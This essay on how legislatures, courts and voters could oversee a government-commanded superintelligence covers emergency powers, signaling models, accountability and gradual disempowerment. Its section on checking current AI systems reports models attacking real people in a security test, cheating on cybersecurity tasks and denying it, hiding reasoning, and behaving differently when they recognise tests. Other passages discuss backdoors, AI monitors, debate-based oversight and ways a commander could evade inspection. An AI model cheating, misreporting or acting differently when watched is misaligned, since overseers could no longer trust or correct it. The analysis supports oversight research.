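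A president who can predict and shape public reactions, and govern without much help from other people, has less need for trust, which is a serious difficulty for Posner and Vermeule. They may also underrate law, since Truman gave up the steel mills and Trump lost his tariffs. They could reply that both presidents obeyed the courts because defiance would have lost them support, but that reply again depends on the president needing support.

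The most detailed legal proposal is *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), which the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (not the Ackerman who wants to confiscate the AI companies) wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It proposes that states of emergency end automatically unless the legislature renews them by increasingly large majorities.

| Stage | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| About the first week | None; the executive acts alone |
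| The next two or three months | A simple majority |
| The next two months | 60 percent |
| The next two months | 70 percent |
| Every two months after that | 80 percent |

By the last stage of Ackerman's proposal, 21 of 100 senators could end an emergency. The proposal would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. South Africa already has a milder version of the voting rule, in which extensions after the first need 60 percent of the National Assembly.

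France provides a rough test of rising thresholds, although its law requires only simple majorities. The government declared an emergency during the Paris attacks of November 2015, and the National Assembly extended it that month by 551 votes to 6 and in February 2016 by 212 to 31. In May the vote was 46 to 20, just under 70 percent. That would have been too low on Ackerman's timetable, so the government would probably have had to persuade some of the 500 or so absent members to turn up to keep the emergency going. In July, after a lorry driver killed 86 people in Nice, the vote was 489 to 26. Rising thresholds can therefore end an emergency once legislators lose interest in it, but they do little while legislators are frightened.

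The week that Ackerman allows before the first vote is too long for a superintelligence, and legislators would have to cut it to hours. But his deadlines would be easier to enforce on a superintelligence than on police officers, who can go on using emergency powers after they lapse until somebody catches them. Engineers could build the timetable into the system, so that it stopped accepting emergency orders at the deadline unless it received proof of the required vote. They would have to do this before the emergency, because a president who has already gained command can order them to leave it out.

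### Emergencies and democratic decline

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) that democracies were 75 percent more likely to decline under a state of emergency than without one. Their data covered 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. If the usual risk were 4 percent a year, for example, it would be 7 percent under a state of emergency, so most democracies would still not decline in any given year of emergency.

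The study cannot fully show that states of emergency cause the decline. A war or an economic collapse may lead to a state of emergency and separately damage democracy. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may also declare an emergency as a first step, and banning such declarations might just make that leader choose another method. Only a quarter of the self-coup attempts that Chin and Wright counted involved declaring an emergency.

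Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared constitutions and found that the more power a constitution gave the executive in emergencies, the more people died in natural disasters of similar severity. The explanation they found most plausible was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. This challenges the argument that a competent response requires accepting emergency powers. The finding may not apply to a government with a superintelligence, which would make almost any government's response more competent, but the government would still be tempted to use the disaster to gain power.

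### Whether AI makes emergencies permanent

Rozenshtein argues that emergency powers have stayed within bounds mainly because emergencies end. He thinks AI would change this because it favors attackers over defenders, creating a threat that never recedes. In his example, a foreign power uses AI to attack the power grid, the banks or the water supply. Within hours, the president invokes the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Defense Production Act and inherent presidential authority. Software begins monitoring all network traffic and screening financial transactions. The crisis ends in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays in place for the next one.

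The historical part of this argument is doubtful. Rozenshtein himself counts more than 40 national emergencies in force, and a Senate committee found in 1973 that the country had been in a declared emergency continuously since 1933. President Obama declared one for cyberattacks in April 2015, and his successors have renewed it. It has mostly produced sanctions on foreign hackers, and few Americans have noticed it. Emergencies thus became permanent without AI, but those have been fairly mild.

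Rozenshtein's claim is more plausible if it means that AI would make intrusive emergencies permanent. Intrusive measures used to require many people. During the Second World War, the American government employed more than 14,000 people to censor mail and other messages, and it closed the office within months of Japan's surrender. A superintelligence could read everyone's messages without a large staff who would want the work to end. But emergency powers can also become permanent without AI. Just before France's state of emergency ended in November 2017, a new law made several of the emergency powers permanent.

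The claim that the threat would never recede is harder to judge. An obedient superintelligence would defend networks as well as attack them, and might repair damaged ports before an emergency could be declared. A government with the stronger system could face fewer real emergencies than governments do now. But it could not be sure what a rival's system would do next, and a president needs only a plausible fear to declare an emergency.

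Rozenshtein suggests that Congress limit emergencies to 30 or 60 days unless it renews them, but concedes that a president could veto the limit. A superintelligence could do a lot even in 30 days, so the limit would be more effective if it also required the system to delete the data it had collected and close any access it had gained to other people's networks.

### When the system decides what counts as an emergency

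Rozenshtein also warns that the president's own AI may soon assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency. An obedient system would answer honestly if the president wanted it to, but the president would still choose the question. Instead of asking how likely another attack is this month, the president could ask for the best case for declaring an emergency and get a strong legal brief in which every sentence might be true. Courts defer to presidents in emergencies partly because presidents know more than judges do, and a judge would find it very hard to rebut that brief.

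Deciding whether to declare an emergency is partly a value judgment. The system might estimate a 2 percent chance of a major blackout this winter, but no amount of intelligence can settle whether that is enough to suspend normal law. Whoever sets the threshold would be sovereign in Carl Schmitt's sense, the one who decides on the exception to normal law. A system that watched every network in the world would find some serious threat on any given day. If the president set the threshold low enough, the emergency would never end, even if the system always reported accurately that the threshold had been met.

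Acting automatically on such assessments is also dangerous. In Rozenshtein's account of an attack on the power grid, the military's AI calculates a 99.7 percent probability that a foreign probe is preparation for an attack, and it strikes back. If it acted on a thousand such assessments in a year, and the probability was accurate each time, about three of the strikes would hit a country that had planned no attack.

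Rossiter's rule suggests separating the assessment from the person who gains power from it. The legislature could write the questions and thresholds into law before any crisis, and require the system to send its answers to legislators, a court and the president at the same time. An honest answer could then expose a pretext. If the president blamed a foreign government for the attack on the ports, but the system reported that an American criminal gang was probably responsible, the president could not easily claim the powers that Congress reserved for threats from abroad.

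## Oversight by people who depend on the superintelligence for information

If legislators received the system's honest assessment of an emergency, they could tell whether a president was exaggerating it. Usually, though, they would hear only what the president wanted them to know. Politicians have long had the same problem with human officials.

### The amateur and the expert

The German sociologist Max Weber thought this problem was built into modern government. In *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922, he compared a politician facing trained officials to an amateur facing an expert. The politician has the legal authority, but the officials know the files, the rules and what their predecessors tried.

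Officials widen this gap by keeping secrets. Weber accepted that there are good reasons for some secrecy, but thought bureaucracies take it much further to protect themselves from criticism. He called the "official secret" bureaucracy's own invention, and wrote that officials fight a parliament's attempts to get its own expert knowledge because they prefer "a poorly informed and hence a powerless legislature" (as translated in Harper's *Weber*, 2009).

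The commander of an obedient superintelligence might want to mislead the people who oversee it and could order it to do so, even though the system would have no interest of its own in misleading anyone. The commander would have both an official's motive for secrecy and the help of an expert far more capable than any official. Dictators are also misled by false reports, but an obedient system would solve that problem only for them.

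### Inspections and complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes two ways for a legislature to watch the executive. In "police patrols", it regularly inspects a sample of an agency's work. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and investigates when they do. Congress relied mostly on complaints, which critics took for laziness. McCubbins and Schwartz thought it was sensible, because inspectors spend most of their time on work that has harmed nobody, while people with a grievance find problems without Congress having to search for them.

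Overseers who wait for complaints will miss harms that no outsider can detect. The hospital in the neutral country might not know whom to blame for its failed servers, and a politician may not know that a superintelligence has searched their tax returns. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme, COINTELPRO, to disrupt political groups, including civil rights organisations. It came to light largely because burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971 and sent copies to newspapers and members of Congress.

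Regular inspection can find abuses that no victim reports, but it is poor at finding rare ones, and a few illegal tasks might be enough to keep a leader in power. Suppose inspectors check a random 1 percent of the system's tasks. They would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one illegal task if there were 500, but only a 1 percent chance if there were one.

Inspectors also need access. In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began to investigate how the CIA had interrogated terrorism suspects. The CIA gave the committee's staff more than six million pages of documents but made them work in a building it had leased, on computers it supplied. In 2010 CIA personnel removed about 900 documents from those computers. The CIA's inspector general later found that employees had improperly searched the part of the network reserved for the Senate staff. The committee still produced a damning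 report, but it took years. Its staff could read the documents themselves, whereas people overseeing a superintelligence would probably need an AI system to find, sort and explain the records.

### What a biased adviser can tell you

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much a listener can learn from an adviser with different aims. Suppose a committee decides what share of the superintelligence's computers the president may use for cyber operations, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The committee's ideal share equals the level of foreign threat, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The president knows the threat level and always wants a share larger than the committee's ideal by a fixed amount, *b*. The committee knows *b* but cannot check what the president tells it.

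An exact report would be worthless, because a president whose word the committee took would simply add *b* to the true figure. The president can still credibly report a broad category. The most informative report has *N* categories, where *N* is the largest whole number that satisfies

$$2N(N-1)b < 1$$

If *b* is 1/20, three categories give 0.6, which is small enough, and four give 1.2, which is too large. The best possible report therefore looks like this:

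| President's report | Actual threat | Share the committee allows |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

At a threat of 0.13, the president wants a share of about 0.18, which is equally far from 0.07 and 0.30. When the threat is lower, the president prefers the smaller share and has no reason to exaggerate. The categories get wider as the threat rises, so the committee gets the least precise information about the most serious threats.

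If *b* is 1/4, even two categories give exactly 1, and the value must be less than 1. That leaves a single category, so the report contains no information. The committee ignores the president and always allows a share of 0.5.

The committee in this model lacks information but is never fooled, and its ignorance hurts the president too. A president who faces a threat of 0.95 cannot get more than 0.73 of the computers, even though the committee would grant more if it knew how large the threat was. That gives an honest president a reason to let the committee question the system directly. If the system answered without favoring the president, *b* would be zero and there would be no limit to how much the committee could learn.

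Real committees are worse off in some ways. They rarely know how far a leader's aims differ from theirs, and a superintelligence could write a report so persuasive that members fail to discount it. Members of the president's own party have aims closer to the president's, so they can expect better information, but they are also less likely to object to what they hear.

Suppose instead that the president may withhold the system's records but can't falsify them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that a sceptical listener can then learn everything. If the committee assumes the worst about any missing record, a president who has done nothing wrong will produce it. One who has done something slightly wrong will also produce it, to avoid looking worse, and so on for progressively more serious wrongdoing. The argument fails if the president might have an innocent reason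 for withholding a record, and national security provides one for almost any record.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the combination of opaque AI and official secrecy a "double black box". As Rozenshtein explains, the inner box is the AI, whose reasoning even its designers cannot fully explain, and the outer box is national security secrecy. The executive can classify the details of an operation and keep evidence out of court, and Congress depends on the executive for the information it needs to investigate.

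Access to the system's records without the ability to interpret them, or the reverse, does not help overseers much. A senator with every security clearance could receive all the records and be unable to interpret them, while an engineer who could interpret them might not have the clearance. Speed makes oversight even harder. In Rozenshtein's story of a three-minute counterattack on a foreign military, congressional leaders learn of it from CNN later that day.

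The commander of an obedient superintelligence could order it to explain its reasoning in plain language. Other people could ask for an explanation only if the commander or the law allowed them to.

National security secrecy can conceal embarrassing facts as well as military secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash asked for the accident report. The Air Force said that releasing it would endanger national security, and the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. One victim's daughter found a declassified copy in 2000. She saw no military secrets in it, but it showed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields meant to reduce the risk of fire.

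### How well people can check AI systems now

Some of today's AI systems conceal things without being told to. How often people catch them is a rough guide to how often overseers would catch a system hiding something on its commander's orders. It probably overstates the overseers' chances, because the people checking now are mostly the builders or testers the builders invited.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts for a report published in May 2026. Its lead author, Taylor (2026), writes in a summary in *Loss of Oversight* that people can oversee current models largely because of features that may not last. The most useful of these is that models often write out their reasoning in readable text, known as a chain of thought. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and finds that the methods that might replace current oversight are not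 ready. It rates those dangers only for the period before AI research is fully automated, so the ratings do not cover a superintelligence.

AISI has since tracked these features in its tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. One cause is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

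Even when a model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning may be a poor guide to what it is doing. During an AISI security test in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

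Asking a model what it did is not reliable either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five of the leading models AISI tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

Models can also recognise a test. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested affected a real choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for doing little to estimate how this changed the model's behaviour. The simpler danger for political overseers is that a commander could order the system to behave perfectly whenever it suspected an inspection.

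Researchers are trying to look inside the models instead. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a method that turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading and answering, into text. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and toward tools that could improve safety within 18 months. Some of these tools already support monitors that Anthropic uses, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. If they improve, an overseer might be able to get information from a system that had been ordered to say nothing. But the overseer would need access to the computers running the system, which the commander might refuse.

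Other experiments test whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that people answering questions about a story they had not read were right 60 percent of the time without help and 88 percent of the time after two AI models that had read it argued for opposite answers. That is encouraging for legislators, who are in a similar position. Joshua Engels and colleagues got worse results in 2025, when they measured how well supervision works in four games as the gap in ability grows. When the gap was equivalent to one chess player scoring about ten points for each point the other scores, the supervisor succeeded in about half of the debates but in only 9 to 14 percent of the other games, one of which involved finding flaws hidden in computer code. The gap between a legislator and a superintelligence would be far larger. Debate also requires both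 sides to try to win, and a commander who controlled both could tell one of them to lose.

### Reading the orders

Overseers of an obedient system may not have to understand the machine, because they could read the commander's orders. Orders are in ordinary language, and there are far fewer of them than actions the system takes. If a president gave 200 orders a day, a committee's staff could read them all by the evening. They could see what was wrong with an order like "find out which judges have money troubles" without any interpretability research.

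A commander who knew a committee was reading the orders would word them more carefully. In 1170 four knights murdered Archbishop Thomas Becket after hearing King Henry II rage about him, and the king could say he had never ordered it. A superintelligence that had learned its commander's wishes might need even less of a hint. Before acting on an order, the system should therefore record how it interprets the order and what it plans to do. The record would be longer, but overseers could concentrate on the orders with the most serious effects.

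### Who could switch the safeguards off

The record of orders would protect nobody if the commander could tell the system to stop keeping it. Every other proposal for keeping overseers informed has the same weakness, so each one needs a rule about who may cancel it.

A legislature could require the system to answer its overseers truthfully, whatever the commander wanted. This would give the overseers command of the system in one narrow respect, but they would still need permission to use the answers. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden already knew from secret briefings that this was false, so a truthful system would have told him little new, but he could not say publicly that Clapper was wrong. Most Americans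 learned the truth three months later from Edward Snowden's leaks.

Whoever can retrain the system can remove its duty to tell the truth. A commander could also leave the official copy unchanged and run another without the duty. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how Congress could be confident that a government system has no backdoor that makes it break the law under certain conditions. Overseers could keep a digital fingerprint of the model they approved and compare it with the one in use. That would reveal a later change, but not a backdoor that was there from the start, and it would work only on computers the overseers knew about and could access.

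Automatic reports would spare overseers from having to know what to ask. American law already requires something similar of human officials. When the intelligence agencies' inspector general finds a complaint urgent and credible, the director of national intelligence has seven days to send it to Congress's intelligence committees. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The acting director withheld the complaint, and Justice Department lawyers supported him, arguing that it was not an "urgent concern" under the law. The committees learned of it because the inspector general told them it existed.

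A machine would have sent that complaint on time, unless those lawyers had changed its definition of "urgent". The committee should therefore have to approve any change to the definition. The system could also send a message every day, even when it had nothing to report, so that nobody could stop the reports without the committee noticing.

A government can also delay the publication of an oversight committee's findings. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee cannot publish a report until the prime minister has cleared it. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, and he did not clear it before the general election that December. The report was not published until July 2020. A committee that received automatic reports on a superintelligence would need the right to tell the public at least that it had found a serious abuse.

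Legislators would probably want an AI auditor, just as they might want AI to help them draft laws. Developers already do this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to monitor another, though AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques. An auditor much weaker than the superintelligence would miss a lot, and one from the same builder might share the superintelligence's hidden flaws.

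The auditor also needs a human employer whom the commander can't dismiss. Rozenshtein suggests an independent inspector general for AI, with technical experts and access to classified systems, but warns that the agencies under inspection might capture the office. A president might also dismiss the inspector general, as President Trump did with about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025. A judge later ruled that he had broken a law requiring 30 days' notice to Congress, but declined to reinstate them.

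The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, would be a safer place for an AI auditor. The president cannot dismiss its head, and although *Bowsher v. Synar* forbids officials whom Congress can remove from carrying out the laws, it lets them audit. But the executive can still refuse to hand over records. In 2002 a judge dismissed the office's lawsuit for documents from Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. Engineers would therefore have to give the AI auditor a permanent connection to the superintelligence's records before the executive had anything to hide. Britain's chief auditor has similar protection because removal requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament, though a government with a large majority in the Commons could win one of those votes.

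The oldest safeguard against abuse is a human witness who reports it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that government AI will not report abuses by default, because its builders will design it to protect secrets. They ask whether AI tools could give human whistleblowers an anonymous, untraceable way to contact Congress. That might work against an ordinary agency, but not against a commander whose superintelligence could identify the whistleblower by comparing everyone's movements and writing styles. If only three people knew about an order, the commander could probably find the source even without a superintelligence.

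Witnesses would therefore need secure jobs more than anonymity. America's nuclear regulator stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They can walk around whenever they like, the plant's owner cannot fire them, and they must move on after seven years so they do not become too friendly with the staff. A legislature could likewise station observers wherever the commander gives orders to the superintelligence, and let the opposition choose some of them.

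Rozenshtein worries that people who must approve an AI's decisions will turn into rubber stamps. Observers would have an easier job, because recording who ordered what takes much less expertise than judging whether an attack on a foreign network is wise. The commander might still lock the observers out or give orders from another room. The system could prevent this by accepting orders only while an observer was logged in. The observers could then block all orders by staying away, so there would have to be enough of them, from more than one party, that no faction could do this alone.

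## What democratic accountability would require

If the president told the superintelligence to read judges' private messages, an observer sitting beside the president could reveal it. Whether the disclosure matters depends on what anyone can then do to the president.

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, as when Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism, lost her reputation and career partly through bad publicity. Someone other than the forum can also impose them. For example, an ombudsman can expose waste and leave parliament to act on it. But consequences must be possible, because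 otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

Bovens traces the idea of accountability to William I of England, who in 1085 made landowners account to him for everything they held. Rulers became accountable to their subjects only much later. A president who could use a superintelligence to audit every citizen, and whom voters could not remove, would more or less restore William's arrangement.

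### Which part fails first

A president would face no consequences from parliament or the courts if machines loyal to the president had replaced the police and officials who enforce votes and court sentences. This could happen even as the president's explanations improved, which they might if the president had a superintelligence that outmatched every court, parliament, newspaper and army in the country. Parliament could ask for a justification and get 300 clear pages within minutes. Hearings would continue, newspapers would criticise, and members could still vote to condemn the president.

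The power to impose consequences on a president would therefore probably be the first part of accountability to fail, and people might not notice until they tried to use it. The other parts would then weaken too, because a president who fears no consequences can stop answering awkward questions.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers an AI that itself holds public authority. Rost finds sanctions the easiest part of accountability to achieve, though a very capable AI might evade them. The larger obstacle, for Rost, is that nobody could understand the AI's reasons. If a president commands the AI instead, voters can understand the president's motives quite well but may be unable to remove the president.

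*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen as saying that accountability includes "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning inappropriate conduct". Democracies have rarely had to think about building these capabilities, because their courts and parliaments could rely on existing officials.

### What an election can deter

A simple model shows how much depends on removal. A leader is considering an abuse worth *g*, such as searching opponents' medical records. Voters will find out and vote against the leader at the next election. Future office is worth *V* to the leader, and *q* is the chance that losing an election really removes them. A leader who cares only about personal gain resists the abuse only if

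$$g \le qV$$

With *g* = 30 and *V* = 100, a leader facing a *q* of 0.9 expects to lose 90 and holds back. At a *q* of 0.2, the expected loss is 20, so the leader goes ahead even though the voters are just as angry.

Elections are worst at deterring abuses that undermine elections themselves, because the *q* that matters is the one after the abuse. Suppose *q* starts at 0.9, but the abuse is retraining the system to keep obeying the leader after a defeat, which lowers *q* to 0.2. The leader then compares a gain of 30 with a loss of 20 and goes ahead. If the retraining lowered *q* to zero, even a tiny gain would be enough.

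Voters may also fail to notice an abuse, or may not care. If *p* is the chance that they would vote the leader out over it, the condition becomes *g* ≤ *pqV*. Incumbents win about four in five elections on average, according to a review of a book by the political scientist Adam Przeworski on the legal site Jotwell. Przeworski attributes this to the advantages of holding office. For presidents in their last permitted term, *V* is close to zero, so elections barely deter them.

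### Why losers leave office

In established democracies, leaders who lose elections usually leave office, even though they often command the army. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), argues that losers might leave even if a coin toss chose the government. They could fight, but if they have a good enough chance of winning a later toss, they do better to wait.

Suppose a party values a term in office at 70 and a term in opposition at 30, and has even odds at each election. A government that loses and leaves can expect 30 from the next term and 50 from the one after, for a total of 80. If it refuses to leave, it must fight for the full 100 from each term. With an even chance of winning and 60 lost in the fight, refusing is worth 0.5 × 200 − 60 = 40, so the government leaves. A superintelligence might raise its chance of winning to 95 percent and reduce the amount lost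 to 10, which would make refusing worth 180, compared with 80 for leaving.

Przeworski also compares voting to "flexing muscles", because a real vote, unlike a coin toss, shows roughly how many people would be on each side in a fight. He accepts that this stops working when fighting becomes a technical profession and numbers no longer decide it. Democracies have survived professional armies, so losing this information does not by itself end democracy, but professional soldiers can still refuse to fight their neighbours. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) models why rulers hold elections and obey the results, and it assumes that citizens can always protest or rebel. A leader with an obedient superintelligence might make that assumption false.

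Przeworski thinks rival parties could not replace elections with a permanent deal that divided power according to their strength, because no deal can cover every situation. Somebody has to decide whatever it leaves open, and a permanent holder of that power would use it to weaken the others until the deal was worthless. Parties therefore settle what they can in a constitution and take turns deciding the rest. Command of a superintelligence would consist largely of decisions that no constitution had foreseen, which is a good reason for that command to change hands.

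Taking turns in power works only if each party expects to get another turn. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* describes how this expectation can weaken. If one party tries to overturn an election, its rivals may conclude that they would never win again under that party, and become less willing to follow the rules themselves. A superintelligence could weaken the expectation before anyone had misused it, because even a president who would never rig an election might refuse to hand the system to an opponent for fear that the opponent would.

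The historical record is somewhat reassuring. Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, examined more than 3,000 elections since 1788 and found that a first peaceful change of government is hard to achieve, but that countries that manage one often continue to change governments peacefully. He also noted in a 1999 essay that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1976. The democracies most likely to build a superintelligence are much richer than that and are used to peaceful changes of government. However, this record, like the record of self-coups, is weaker evidence about a leader who needs hardly anyone's help.

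### Holding the human commander responsible

Some people would say that nobody has to hold a machine to account, because the person who commands it can answer for everything it does. Bovens calls the version of this in human organisations "one for all": the minister takes the blame in public and deals with subordinates in private. In a large organisation it can be hard to find anyone to blame, because so many people contributed to the mistake. With an obedient superintelligence, finding that person would be easier, since all its actions would trace back to somebody's orders. A court could ask why the president had ordered an attack without protecting hospitals, even if it did not know how the system had disabled a hospital's servers.

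This seems right about who should be held accountable, but it relies on a high *q* and can be as harsh as Britain's old rule for ministers. If a country punished presidents for accidents nobody could have foreseen, they might also become too cautious to use the system, or might hide its mistakes. And accountability comes after the event, so the most dangerous orders would still need joint consent.

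### Citizens whom a leader could ignore

A president might command a superintelligence for years and never abuse it. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, argues that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person is benevolent. He imagines a doorkeeper who leaves several doors open but could shut any of them. A person can go through whichever door they like, but only because the doorkeeper allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* recounts a similar point Joseph Priestley made about Britain's lightly taxed American colonies, that a power that could take one penny from the colonists could also take their last.

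Critics object that this is just a complicated way of worrying about the risk of interference. If the president is certain to leave people alone, they think those people are no less free. Pettit answers that one can lower the risk by making a master kinder or by reducing his power over people, but only reducing his power makes them free. Reducing the president's power is also more practical here, because command will pass to successors and nobody can know how kind they will be.

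The philosopher Thomas Simpson raises a harder objection. If citizens together are strong enough to restrain a government, they can also gang up on any individual, so everyone is always at somebody's mercy. Pettit replies that the people could muster such broad support only for complaints against the government. Whether or not this reply succeeds, it can't be used to defend a commander with a superintelligence, who would not need broad support for anything.

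Pettit wants the state to act, and he proposes a "tough-luck test" for it. A state passes if people who dislike a decision have reason to blame bad luck rather than a government that is hostile or indifferent to them. To pass, it needs elections, legal limits on officials, and ways to challenge those officials in the courts, the press and the streets.

Philosophers who share Pettit's general view disagree about what stops power from being arbitrary. Some think well-known rules that reliably control it are enough, while others think the people affected must control it themselves. Engineers could satisfy the first group by building permanent limits into a superintelligence, but the second would ask who chose the limits and whether citizens could change them. Pettit wants citizens to be able to amend the rules, except in ways that let one group take power over the rest. That standard is sensible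 for a superintelligence too, since permanent rules written before anyone had used one would probably contain serious mistakes.

### Judging work that nobody can follow

Rost argues that theories of good government assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that the people who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. In human institutions, one part of accountability can make up for weakness in another. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually appoint a new one. If overseers can't evaluate the work at all, every part fails at once, because overseers can't assess the explanation, ask a useful question or tell when to punish.

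Some of this opacity is just secrecy, which a government can fix. Judges in Wisconsin have used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit another crime, and its developer kept the method secret for commercial reasons. Anyone given the method could have understood it. Rost worries more about reasoning that no human could follow even with full access.

One could object that Rost guarantees the result by taking theories that require citizens to understand their government and applying them to a mind that nobody can understand. Rost replies that the same framework produces mixed results for existing institutions. That is not quite enough, since a framework that is fair to every human institution could still make it impossible for a superhuman one to pass. Rost's better reply is that the failure exposes an assumption political theorists never had to state, because it had always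 been true.

Much of this difficulty goes away when a human is in command, because people can read the orders and judge many results directly, as patients judge a surgeon by how many people recover. The difficulty remains when only the system can tell what its work achieved. If a president claims that a secret attack on a foreign network prevented a war, outsiders cannot check what would have happened without it. Rost suggests restricting a governing AI to fields where people can judge it by results. That would work for medicine and transport but exclude much of defence and intelligence, where governments would most want to use a superintelligence.

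### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Citizens could also lose control gradually, without any leader trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments serve people largely because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. States that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments funded mainly by oil need less from their people and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, people might still vote, but a government would lose little by ignoring what they wanted.

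This slower process would also lower *q*. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and put Wolfgang Kapp in charge of the German government. A general strike shut down the city, many officials refused his orders, and he gave up after four days. If a superintelligence had been running the trams, power stations and ministries on Kapp's orders, the strikers would have lost their wages and done little to disrupt his government.

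Sharing the wealth from AI would help people live, but it might not restore their influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when people depend on the state for their income, the state gains leverage over them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxes on AI, argues that governments should pass them early, while they still have a reason to care about citizens. Early action seems wise, but a tax on AI also gives the government revenue that does not depend on citizens' work. The tax would protect people better if the law required part of the revenue to go directly to them and made the payments hard to stop.

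The comparison with oil states is only partly convincing. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government gains a new source of income. But Norway's government still depends on its people's work and taxes, so its example doesn't show whether democracy would survive if a government needed neither.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and his colleagues describe a society sliding toward disaster without meaningful opposition. People form movements, parties take sides, and fear of a technology can change its course before it arrives. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats the decline as inevitable. The timing of opposition also matters, because a strike against automation works only while the strikers' work is still needed.

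### Better-informed citizens

AI might also make citizens stronger. Bullock and colleagues describe freedom as a "narrow corridor" between a state that dominates society and one too weak to govern it. They think AI could push a country out of this corridor on either side, but they also hope for new forms of citizen participation. In a piece for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Bullock proposes letting people audit automated decisions and requiring a human official to approve the most important ones.

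*The Division of Understanding* (2026) argues that people use knowledge from their jobs when they vote, so losing those jobs could make them worse judges of policy. A personal AI assistant could read the national budget, explain how a new law would affect its owner's street, and draft an appeal against a tax bill. A good one might more than make up for the lost knowledge, provided that the commander could not influence its advice.

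In the electoral model, better information raises *p*, the chance that voters punish an abuse. With *g* = 30, *V* = 100 and *q* = 0.9, raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the leader's expected loss from 27 to 54, which exceeds *g* and so deters the abuse. But if *q* is only 0.2, the expected loss cannot exceed 20 even if voters are fully informed, so informing citizens helps much less in a country that can't reliably remove its leaders.

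### Tests for any proposed commander

These questions apply equally to a president, a committee, a general or a party. If an unelected board holds command, Tucker's conditions for independent agencies also apply.

| Question | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Whose orders does the system follow the morning after the commander loses office? | The successor's, without the old commander's help | The old commander's, until they hand over the credentials |
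| Who would carry out a penalty against the commander? | People or systems the commander does not control | The superintelligence itself, on the commander's orders |
| Could the commander ignore a widespread objection at no cost? | No; courts, voters or another body could force a change | Yes, though the present commander never would |
| Can outsiders judge the results? | An independent office measures them | Only the system can tell what it achieved |
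| Would the commander's supporters accept a rival in the same post? | Yes, because they expect another turn | No, because they fear they would never get it back |
| What does the commander still need from ordinary people? | Their votes, and work that nobody else can do | Nothing |
| Who can change the answers to these questions? | Several parties together, openly | The commander alone |

The first two questions matter most, because a commander nobody can remove or punish can change the answers to the rest. Poor measurement of results is less serious, since voters can still dismiss a leader they no longer trust without having to prove what the system did.

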